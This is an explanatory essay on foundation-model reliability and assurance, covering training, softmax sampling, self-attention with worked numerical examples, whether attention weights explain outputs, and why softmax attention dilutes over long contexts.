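# Self-attention, next-token prediction and the reliability of foundation models

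## Foundation models, and what it means to rely on one

A foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train once on broad data, and that they or others then adapt to many tasks. The best-known examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but others generate images or video. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They found "language model" too narrow, and "general-purpose model" didn't convey that the model is unfinished until someone adapts it. They also wanted the term to suggest a building's foundation, which endangers whatever stands on it if it is bad, and they wrote that they could not yet tell whether foundation models were trustworthy.

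Foundation models are hard to rely on partly because nobody designs their behaviour directly. It comes out of training. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could perform a new task from a description in its prompt. Bommasani and colleagues point out that its makers had neither trained it to do this nor expected it. Reliance is also difficult because many products are built on a few models, and each product inherits the flaws of its model.

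### The working parts

A language model takes in and puts out tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Unreliable" might be one token or split into "un" and "reliable", depending on the vocabulary the model's developers chose. The context window is the longest stretch of tokens the model can take into account at once, and text outside it has no effect on the output.

The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, often thousands of them. The dot product compares two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For (2, 1) and (3, −1), it is 6 − 1 = 5. The dot product is large and positive when two long vectors point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions, so it can serve as a score for how well two pieces of information match. In self-attention, each position in a text takes in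 a weighted mix of information from other positions, and the weights are calculated from scores of this kind.

The parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the model that fix how it turns input into output. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them and GPT-3 had 175 billion. No engineer could set so many by hand, and training finds them by gradient descent. A single number, the loss, measures how wrong the model's current output is. For each parameter w, the training software works out the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if w rose a little, and then moves w a small step the other way:

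w_new = w_old − η × slope

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, with a current value of 5, and its loss is (w − 3)². The slope at 5 is 4, so with η = 0.1 the parameter moves to 4.6 and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. Further steps bring w closer to 3. Real training updates billions of parameters at once in this way, using a new batch of text for each step. It adjusts each parameter to lower the loss but leaves no record of what the parameter is for.

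The model's last step produces a list of scores, one for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, which then serve as probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can usually choose. Take the text "The train leaves at" and pretend that only three tokens could follow, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

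| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noon | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| six | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| dawn | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top token, and a high one spreads it out. Neither changes the tokens' ranking or reduces any token's probability to exactly zero. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, which is the simplest reason the same question can get different answers. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the highest-scoring token instead. Even that does not guarantee identical output, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

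### From collected text to a working system

Earlier language models were mostly recurrent networks, which processed a text one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation system, which let it draw on every word of the source sentence and give more weight to those that mattered for the next word of the translation. In 2017 a team at Google built the transformer, a network that uses attention without recurrence. A transformer can process all the positions of a training text in parallel, and Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, credit this with making exceptionally large models feasible to train. OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT followed in 2018. GPT learned to predict the next word from those before it, while BERT learned to fill in a missing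 word from the words on both sides, as in "I like ___ sprouts". Today's chatbots descend from the GPT line.

To build a foundation model, developers first collect text such as web pages, books and computer code, then filter it and remove duplicates. Next comes pretraining, which usually takes most of the computation. The model is trained to predict the next token by assigning a probability to every possible one, and the loss is high when the actual next token was given a low probability. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token. Bommasani and colleagues stress the importance of this, since the cost of human labelling had put a practical limit on earlier methods.

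The result is a base model, which has been trained only to continue text. If the prompt is a question, the model may answer it, or it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

Developers turn the base model into an assistant by post-training. In fine-tuning, they continue training it on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically instructions paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, and training raises the probability of those that score well. The score may come from a reward model, which is a second network trained on people's comparisons between answers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The score may also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is right. Developers mix and repeat these steps, but fine-tuning generally comes first.

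Once deployed, the model becomes one component among several. A company adds standing instructions, access to documents, a memory, and software tools that let the model search the web, run code or change a database. Engineers call a model an agent when it takes a series of actions through such tools. Pan, Hong and Xie argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) that the whole system should be assessed, including the people who oversee it. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong, although no single part seems to have failed.

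### Four questions about reliability

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failing, over a stated time and in stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, explain why this definition does not transfer directly to agents built on language models. "Failure" is ambiguous, since an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. The range of tasks is open-ended, so there is no fixed mix over which to compute a failure rate. The operating conditions drift as the surrounding software, data and users change. Rabanser and colleagues replace the single probability with four questions that they found recurring in aviation, nuclear power, car making, railways and industrial process control.

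Flight software and railway signalling have to respond in the same way to the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues call this consistency, and illustrate its absence with an airline's refund agent that approves the same request on three attempts out of five. To measure consistency, they run each task several times, take the share p of runs that succeed, compute (2p − 1)² and average over the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Suppose two agents both succeed 60% of the time. If one always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, it scores 1. If the other succeeds on every task three times in five, it scores 0.04. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but can't avoid the second agent's failures that way.

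Robustness concerns small changes, such as a customer writing "end my plan" where the test said "cancel my subscription", a database returning its columns in another order, or a search tool timing out. The measure here is accuracy with the change divided by accuracy without it, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues consider only natural variation and accidental faults, not deliberate attacks. This is a large exclusion, because an attacker searches for a wording that works rather than sampling wordings at random.

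Predictability is about whether anyone can see a failure coming. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways in which a reactor might fail and estimate how likely each is. The nearest equivalent for a language model is calibration, which means that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. In a case against Air Canada, the failure came without warning. The airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow, and a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the company to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that calibration measures would have detected such a failure. They might have over many questions, but one wrong answer doesn't prove that a model is badly calibrated.

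The last question is whether the harm is bounded. Aviation certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours but allows minor faults far more often. Two file-management agents may each complete 80% of their tasks, but one fails by putting documents in the wrong folder and the other by permanently deleting them. Rabanser and colleagues call this dimension safety and score it as one minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the average severity when that happens. They keep it out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide a system that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%. They use "safety" more narrowly than people usually do, to cover the damage done when a legitimate task goes wrong but not whether a model helps people with harmful requests.

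Rabanser and colleagues grant that a perfectly capable model would also be reliable, because a model that is always right is perfectly consistent. But models that make some mistakes can be equally accurate and still differ in consistency, as the pair of agents did. Rabanser and colleagues also grant that more consistency is not always better, since a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be useless.

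The four questions don't cover accuracy, so a calculator that always returns the same wrong sum passes the first. Yang and colleagues include accuracy in their definition of reliability, along with consistency and robustness, and that seems the more natural usage for someone who has to act on an answer. The case for measuring the four separately is that a good accuracy figure can hide a bad result on any of them.

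### Assurance, and what it normally rests on

A system may be reliable without anyone having good reason to think so. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can check, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes an international standard's definition, "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The current edition of that standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), describes a structure in which argument and evidence support the claim. "This model is reliable" is too vague a claim to support. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and evidence, and that the evidence may no longer apply when someone changes the model, the prompt or a tool.

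Airliner software shows the conventional approach at its strictest. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* describes compliance with the DO-178B standard as the main route to regulatory approval for about two decades; its successor, DO-178C, appeared in December 2011. The approach begins with a specification, a list of requirements for what the software must do. The design and code must then trace to that list. NASA's software handbook calls for links in both directions between each requirement and the design and tests that address it, which also helps show that nobody has built anything the requirements did not call for. Finally, engineers test the software against the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests have exercised.

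Even small neural networks strain this scheme. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), who work for aircraft and avionics makers, describe the difficulties in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The intended behaviour is implicit in the training data rather than set out in written requirements. People cannot interpret the weights, so there is little for a trace to connect to. Test coverage becomes meaningless because every neuron helps process every input, so a single test can reach 100%. They add that a trained network is not erratic and responds consistently to similar inputs. That is truer of a fixed network in a cockpit than of a chatbot that samples its words at random from a probability list.

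Still, a neural network can have a specification. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel wrote one for a hypothetical network that finds airport signs in camera images while an aircraft taxis. The system must recognise a sign less than 75 metres away in normal light and clear visibility, respond within 500 milliseconds, and be right at least 95% of the time. From these requirements they derived others for the network itself, including the height of a sign in pixels, and they reviewed the training images as if they were requirements too. They argue that this is enough to meet the aviation standard's objectives for a low-stakes version, which reads the sign aloud to a pilot who can also see it. For versions that brake or steer the aircraft, they found gaps that would need further measures.

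The sign reader has one task, and its designers could say in advance what counts as doing it well. A language model's pretraining task, giving a high probability to the next token, is just as exact. But hardly anyone uses a language model for that. People use it to get legal summaries, working code and medical explanations, and to handle refunds according to policy, though its parameters were learned by predicting text. Which supports of ordinary assurance does such a system lack, and why?

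## How self-attention computes its output

A transformer puts every text through the same long series of multiplications and additions, and whatever it has learned about grammar, law or medicine is stored in the numbers it multiplies by. An engineer who certifies airliner software can point to the code that carries out each requirement, but a transformer has no such code. For example, the next word after "The keys to the cabinet" should be "are", because the subject "keys" is plural, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. No line of the program states this rule, so the arithmetic has to carry the information about "keys" to the position from which the model predicts the verb.

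### From words to vectors

The software first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector that it looks up in a table of parameters. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, used vectors of 512 numbers and a shared English and German vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, so its table held about 19 million parameters. A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so "keys" starts with the same vector whether the text is about doors, pianos or databases. Later layers add what the surrounding words imply.

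Self-attention does not account for word order on its own. It scores two tokens by comparing their vectors, so any two words would get the same score in "the keys to the cabinet" as in "the cabinet to the keys". To encode order, Vaswani and colleagues added a vector to each embedding, made of sines and cosines of the token's position, with wavelengths from about 6 to about 63,000 positions. They also tried learning the position vectors during training and got nearly identical results.

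Most newer models use rotary position encoding, which leaves the embeddings alone and rotates the vectors that self-attention compares. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and turns the point through an angle that grows with the token's position:

angle of pair j at position p = p × b^(−2j/d)

Here d is the number of entries in the vector, and b is a constant, often 10,000. As *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) explains, the dot product of two vectors rotated this way depends on the distance between their positions, not on where they are in the text. Suppose a pair turns by 30° per position, and two tokens both start with the pair (1, 0). At positions 3 and 5, the pairs have turned by 90° and 150°, so they are 60° apart and their dot product is cos 60° = 0.5. At positions 103 and 105, they are still 60° apart, so the dot product is still 0.5.

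The pairs rotate at different speeds. In a vector of 128 numbers with b = 10,000, the fastest pair completes a circle about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. According to *Short Data, Long Context* (2026), fast pairs distinguish nearby tokens and slow pairs encode long-range relationships.

### Queries, keys and values

The model now multiplies the vector x at each position by three matrices of parameters, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get three new vectors:

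q = xW_Q  k = xW_K  v = xW_V

These are the query, the key and the value. The query at one position and the key at another determine how much weight the first position gives to the second. The value is the information that the second position then contributes. (The key in this sense has nothing to do with the keys to the cabinet.)

*Notebook 1*, a teaching text from Purdue University, directly compares the embeddings of the four words "The cat sat down", using small invented vectors, and finds that each word is most similar to itself. Separate matrices, W_Q and W_K, let the model score pairs of words on more than their similarity. Training can find matrices that give a high score to a noun inside a phrase paired with the noun that heads the phrase, even if the two words have little in common.

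Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation as one formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per position, holding the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the number of entries in a query or key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights, and multiplying these weights by V gives a weighted average of the values for each position.

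Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores in a range where training works. Suppose the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each product of two matching entries also has mean 0 and variance 1, so the sum of d_k such products has variance d_k. With 64 entries, a typical score is about 8 away from zero. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a difference of 8 between two tokens' scores makes one weight about 2,981 times the other. The weights then barely respond to small changes in the scores, and gradient descent has almost no slope to follow. Dividing by √64 cuts the difference to 1, which gives weights of 73% and 27% and a slope almost 600 times steeper. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why scaling helps, based on an earlier finding that unscaled dot products did worse than a rival scoring method when d_k was large.

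### The calculation at "cabinet"

This example applies the formula to "The keys to the cabinet", using invented numbers. For brevity, it leaves out both uses of "the", ignores rotation, and gives queries and keys only two entries, so √d_k is √2, or about 1.41. The query at "cabinet" is (2, 0). Each value is a single number that marks plural (+1), singular (−1) or neither (0).

| Token | Key | Dot product with (2, 0) | Scaled score | Weight | Value |
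|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | (3, 0) | 6 | 4.24 | 0.93 | +1 |
| to | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| cabinet | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.06 | −1 |

Multiplying each weight by its value and adding the results gives an output of about 0.88 at "cabinet". This is close to +1, so the head passes on "plural".

The output is a weighted average, so the formula does not select "keys" outright. If the key of "cabinet" were (2, 1) instead of (1, 1), its weight would rise to 0.19 and the output would fall to 0.60. "Keys" would still have by far the largest weight, but the signal would be weaker. A programmer's rule for agreement would either find the subject or fail to, whereas self-attention can produce any degree in between, and small changes in the vectors change that degree.

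During training, the model processes the whole sentence at once, including the "are" that it should predict. If the position at "cabinet" could draw on "are", the model could learn to copy the answer. A causal mask prevents this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero. Each position can then use only itself and the positions before it. One pass through a text of 1,000 tokens therefore trains the model on 1,000 predictions, each based only on the text before the predicted token.

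### Heads, layers and the final scores

A single weighted average of everything relevant would blur different kinds of information. At "cabinet", a good prediction may require knowing whether the subject is singular or plural, what the text is about and whether the sentence is a question. Transformers therefore run several attention heads in parallel, each with its own W_Q, W_K and W_V. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads with vectors of 64 numbers instead of one head with vectors of 512, which took a similar amount of computation. They then joined the eight outputs end to end and multiplied the result by another matrix, W_O, to produce a vector of 512 numbers.

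Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the same arithmetic in a way that makes a single head easier to follow. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as the token's embedding. Every head computes its result independently and adds it to that vector, which gives the same sums as the version with joined outputs. Elhage and colleagues worked out the consequences on very small models with only attention layers, but later researchers have applied the description to full-sized models.

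Heads add to the stream instead of replacing it, so the position at "cabinet" can hold several facts at once. In the example, W_O might place the 0.88 in an entry that represents the subject's grammatical number, while the fact that "cabinet" itself is singular can stay in a different entry. In a real model, such a fact is usually spread over many entries, which is one reason the stream is hard to inspect.

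After the attention heads comes a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. Its formula in the original transformer is

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The first matrix expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, the max operation replaces every negative number with zero, and the second matrix, W₂, reduces the result back to 512 numbers. At the sizes Vaswani and colleagues used, these two matrices hold about 2.1 million parameters, twice as many as the four matrices in the self-attention step. The max operation lets the layer respond to combinations of features. Suppose a is 1 if a noun phrase has just ended and otherwise 0, and b is 1 if the sentence still lacks a verb and otherwise 0. Then max(0, a + b − 1) is 1 only when both conditions hold, and W₂ can turn that 1 into an entry for "verb due". Like the self-attention step, the layer adds its output to the residual stream.

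Each layer consists of an attention step and a feed-forward step. The original model, built for translation, had six layers in its encoder and six in its decoder, while large models today have several dozen. The model also rescales the vectors at each step to keep the repeated additions from making them too large.

The model scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the vector at the last position and that token's output vector. Suppose the final vector at "cabinet" has two entries, 0.88 for the subject's number and 1 for "verb due", and the vocabulary has three tokens.

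| Next token | Output vector | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| are | (1, 3) | 3.88 | 81% |
| is | (−1, 3) | 2.12 | 14% |
| of | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 5% |

Although the head worked correctly, "is" still has a probability of 14%. With the weaker signal of 0.60, it would have 22%. Real models do far better than this on such a short phrase, but their errors can arise in the same way, when correct information reaches the final scores but is too weak to determine the prediction.

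### What the design gained, and what it costs

Because a recurrent network carries its summary from word to word, training on a text of 1,000 words takes 1,000 steps in sequence, however many processors are available. A self-attention layer takes the same number of sequential steps whatever the length of the text. It also links "keys" directly to the verb, whereas a recurrent network has to preserve information about "keys" through every update between the two words. Vaswani and colleagues expected this direct link to make long-range dependencies easier to learn.

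"Attention Is All You Need" supported its claim about speed with translation results, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The smaller of its two models scored 27.3 from English to German after twelve hours of training on eight graphics processors. It beat every earlier system in the comparison and used no more than about a third of the computation listed for any of them. The larger model scored 28.4. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from the direct links between words and how much from faster training.

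The parallelism speeds up training and prompt processing, but the model still has to generate its reply one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it.

The main computational burden of self-attention is comparing every position with every earlier one. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 scores per head and layer, while a text a thousand times as long needs about 500 billion, a million times as many. This was not a drawback for single sentences. Vaswani and colleagues point out that self-attention takes less computation than recurrence when the text has fewer tokens than the vectors have entries, and a sentence of 50 tokens was well below their 512. An assistant that reads a whole code base processes far more tokens than its vectors have entries.

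Self-attention also uses memory. Because of the causal mask, later tokens can't change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the software computes these once and stores them in the key-value cache. Without the cache, the model would have to process the entire text again for every new token. But the cache grows with every token, in every layer. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's latest model needs 890 bytes per token for the part of its cache that grows with the text, about 437 times less than its first model. The first model therefore used about 389,000 bytes per token, so a million tokens would fill about 389 gigabytes. DeepSeek-AI describes storing and moving the cache as an increasingly prominent bottleneck, now that other changes have reduced the computation.

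### Present-day variants

In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka notes that the open-weight models of 2024 and 2025, whose parameters anyone can download, still closely resemble OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Rotary encoding has replaced the older position vectors, and most of the other changes reduce the computation or memory needed for long texts or very large parameter counts.

Grouped-query attention is the simplest of these ways to save memory. Several heads keep their own queries but share one set of keys and values. Meta's small Llama 3.2 model has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads in each layer, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), so its cache is a quarter of the size it would be with 32 key-value heads. Latent attention stores one compressed vector per token, from which the model can recover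 the keys and values of all its heads. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a fully open model trained on AMD's chips, describes a version of it.

Both methods still compare each query with every earlier token, which sparse attention avoids. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), some layers first merge the cache entries of each short run of tokens into a single entry, using learned weights. A small scoring network, the indexer, then ranks the merged entries for each query, and the layer computes full attention over only the highest-ranked ones. Other layers merge much longer runs and attend to all the merged entries. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that the smaller V4 model has 21 layers that select 512 entries each and 20 that use a cache compressed 128 to 1, which has roughly 7,800 entries for a text of a million tokens. Every layer also keeps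 a window of recent tokens uncompressed, partly because a query may not use the merged entry for its own run, which could contain later tokens.

DeepSeek-AI says the V4 cache for a million tokens is about 2% of the size that a common form of grouped-query attention would need. In V4.1-Flash, which also shares cached entries between layers, generating a token after a million others takes only a quarter more computation than generating one after 4,000. The drawback is that an entry the indexer ranks too low gets no weight at all in that layer, whereas ordinary softmax gives every earlier token at least a tiny weight.

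Some models limit the range of attention instead. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes layers confined to nearby tokens, interleaved with layers that cover the whole text. Hybrid models replace many of the attention layers with linear ones, a partial return to recurrence. Linear layers keep a running summary of fixed size, so their computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. The remaining attention layers are kept to retrieve information the summary has lost. Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which covers ten designs from January and February 2026, presents Alibaba's Qwen3.5 as a continuation of the hybrid approach.

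The mixture of experts, a change to the feed-forward layer, has become just as common. Each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have many parameters without using them all at every step. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a router that selects 8 of 128 experts, plus one that every token uses. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*, a newsletter article, states that every major open-weight model released at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 uses a mixture of experts.

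| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | compressed, partly sparse |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in a lookup memory | 8 billion for the prompt, 16 billion for the reply | sparse, with a cache shared between layers |
| Arcee Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | alternating local and global |
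| Instella-MoE | 16 billion | 2.8 billion | latent |

Rounding differences can change an output even at a temperature of zero. They often arise because the software groups one user's request with others and does the sums in a different order. According to the V4 report, DeepSeek-AI wrote its low-level routines so that the result for a text does not depend on what else is in the batch, and so that training and later use agree to the last bit. Developers can therefore remove this source of inconsistency if they accept the engineering effort and any loss of speed.

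All of this concerns models that outsiders can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the architecture of their leading models, so outsiders cannot say with confidence which of these variants those models use. According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, published weights and detailed technical reports let other teams study a design and build on it. Zhipu AI, for example, put DeepSeek's sparse attention into its GLM-5 model in February 2026. The difference matters for assurance because outside evaluators of a closed model have neither the weights nor a detailed technical report.

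### Why attention weights do not explain an output

Attention weights look like an explanation of a model's output. Software can shade each word of a text by its weight, and in the worked example "keys" would stand out with a weight of 0.93. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned interpretability as a possible side benefit of self-attention and showed heads whose weights seemed to follow sentence structure. If such shading reliably explained the output, it would provide some of the traceability that certifiers find lacking in neural networks.

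Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the idea on recurrent networks with an attention layer, which classified texts or answered questions about them. They first compared the attention weights with a more direct measure of importance, the slope of the output with respect to each word. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures put the words in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated. The correlation was about 0.37 for film reviews and around 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. For a simpler network that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both tasks.

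Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for different attention weights that would give the same answer. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and left the prediction at 0.01, meaning the review was almost certainly negative. They argued that the two sets of weights cannot both be the reason for the prediction, so highlighting the words emphasised by either set would mislead.

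Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the second test, because Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand for each text, independently of the parameters that normally produce them. The test therefore did not show that any trained model would behave this way. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to give the same predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, but their weights differed less from the original weights than the hand-set ones did.

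They also fed the original, equal and alternative weights into a simple network that processed each word separately, to test whether the weights carried useful information. On film reviews, the original weights gave an F1 score of 0.905 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), while equal weights gave 0.863 and the alternative ones only 0.700. On hospital records of anaemia, though, the alternative weights did as well as the originals. On news topics, equal weights had already worked almost as well as learned ones in the full network, so there was little for attention to explain. They concluded that attention can provide an explanation without being the only possible one.

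That reading is reasonable for someone who wants a hint about what a classifier relied on. It is too weak for assurance, which requires knowing what produced the output. The exchange was also about recurrent classifiers, not language models, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* still describes the question as contested in 2026.

For transformers, the formula gives a more basic reason for caution. A token contributes its weight multiplied by its value, and a picture of the weights leaves out the values. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) illustrates this with a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20, which contributes twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. In the worked example, suppose that the value of "keys" were 0.01 instead of 1. All the weights would stay the same, including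 the 0.93 on "keys", but the output would be −0.05, and "is" would become slightly more probable than "are".

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured both factors, the attention weights and the lengths of the vectors they multiply, in BERT, Google's fill-in-the-blank model, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that many heads gave very large weights to punctuation and to the marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors for these tokens were short, so the tokens contributed little to the output. For the separator, weight and length had a correlation of −0.69. They take this as support for the view that a head puts weight on such tokens when it has no useful information to add, since softmax forces the weights to sum to one. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones,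 but their weights showed no such pattern.

Researchers call tokens that collect weight in this way attention sinks. As an alternative to sinks, DeepSeek-V4 adds a term to the softmax that lets a head's weights sum to almost zero. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate the output at many positions, so anyone inspecting attention weights cannot simply ignore sinks.

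Examining the values along with the attention weights would show what one head contributes, but a model has hundreds or thousands of heads. After the first layer, the vector at a position also no longer represents only the word there. By the middle of the network, the vector at "cabinet" contains information about "keys", and a later head that gives "cabinet" a large weight may be using that information. The feed-forward layers then transform the result again, and the attention weights do not record this transformation.

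*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews this history and concludes that raw attention weights are not enough to establish what caused an output. Researchers have therefore turned to interventions, changing one part of the computation and measuring the effect on the rest. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes two such tests. One replaces the value at a position while keeping the attention weights fixed, which tests what information the position supplies. The other removes the attention to that position while keeping the values fixed, which tests whether the connection is needed. In the worked example, replacing the value of "keys" with −1 would cut the probability of "are" from 81% to 12%, with every attention weight unchanged.

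## Where self-attention fails: long inputs, position and serial steps

Self-attention can process ten tokens or a million with the same formula and parameters. But the attention weights change with the length of the text, even when the relevant tokens and their scores stay the same.

### Attention spreads out as the text grows

The weights in a head sum to one, so every added token takes some weight from the others. Suppose a head needs one particular token, and this token scores 5 higher than all the rest, which have equal scores. In a text of n tokens its weight is

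e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1)

Suppose one token's attention score is 5 higher than the scores of all the others, which are equal. Softmax then gives it e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of each other token, which is 60% of the total weight among 100 tokens and 1.5% among 10,000. To keep half the weight among n tokens, its score must be higher by about ln n, which is 4.6 for 100 tokens, 9.2 for 10,000 and 13.8 for a million.

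Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that an ordinary softmax head cannot meet this requirement once the input is long enough. If the gap between its highest and lowest scores never exceeds δ, every weight lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n, so all the weights shrink towards zero as n grows. The gap is bounded because a finite vocabulary gives a bounded set of input vectors, and each layer, including its weighted averages, keeps the vectors bounded. The scores therefore stay within fixed limits however long the text is. The proof applies to heads that attend to the whole text, but not to heads that attend only to a window of nearby tokens.

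The theorem does not give the length at which a particular model will fail. When Veličković and colleagues ran a 4,000-token code file through Google's small Gemma 2B model, the gap averaged 5.7 across its heads. A head with that gap can give one token half the weight only in texts of up to about 300 tokens. The widest gap in the model was 14.8, which could give one token 72% of the weight in a text of a million tokens if all the others had the lowest score.

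They also trained a network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Adding an adaptive temperature, which sharpens the softmax when the weights look too spread out, raised the last two figures only to 57.7% and 14.0%. In large sets a wrong item may have the highest score, and sharpening then favours it. The method did better when they built it into Gemma 2B during fine-tuning, where it improved results on nearly all of thirty textbook algorithms. They still call it ad hoc and say that it does not escape the theorem.

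Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, proposed multiplying every score by s ln n, where s is a number that each head learns. The multiplied scores have no ceiling, so the theorem no longer applies, and a lead of more than 1/s is enough at any length. Sparse attention of the kind that Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) studied in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* replaces softmax with a function called entmax. In the version they used, a token with score z gets the weight

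max(0, z/2 − τ)²

where τ is a threshold that makes the weights sum to one. Any token below the threshold gets exactly zero. The table applies the three functions to the same lead of 5.

| Tokens | Softmax | Scalable-Softmax, s = 0.43 | Entmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.015% | over 99.99% | 100% |

Trained models recover less than one would expect from the table. Nakanishi trained models of 162 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens and tested whether they could find a seven-digit number in much longer ones. With Scalable-Softmax, they still did so fairly reliably at about ten times the training length, where the standard model failed. Nakanishi had also changed the rotary encoding's constant fiftyfold without retraining, which hurt the standard model even on short texts and may explain part of the difference.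 Adding Scalable-Softmax after pretraining brought only part of the gain.

Vasylenko and colleagues compared the methods on small models trained on sequences of 64 tokens. When the task was to look up the value paired with a key in a sequence 1,024 times as long, softmax was right 3.0% of the time, Scalable-Softmax 26.7%, and entmax with a learned scale 95.3%. Without the learned scale, entmax scored 9.3%. Sorting was much harder. Softmax scored zero at twice the training length, and the best version of entmax fell from 79.7% at four times the training length to zero at eight times. Keeping attention on the right token helps a model look things up, but sorting also needs a procedure that works on longer sequences.

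Developers can instead continue training on longer texts, so that fewer inputs exceed the lengths used in training, but this can reduce performance. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 and Ai2's OLMo 3 that differ in context length, and the long-context version was significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. In a separate experiment, language modelling began to deteriorate at every model size tested once the training texts exceeded 8,000 tokens.

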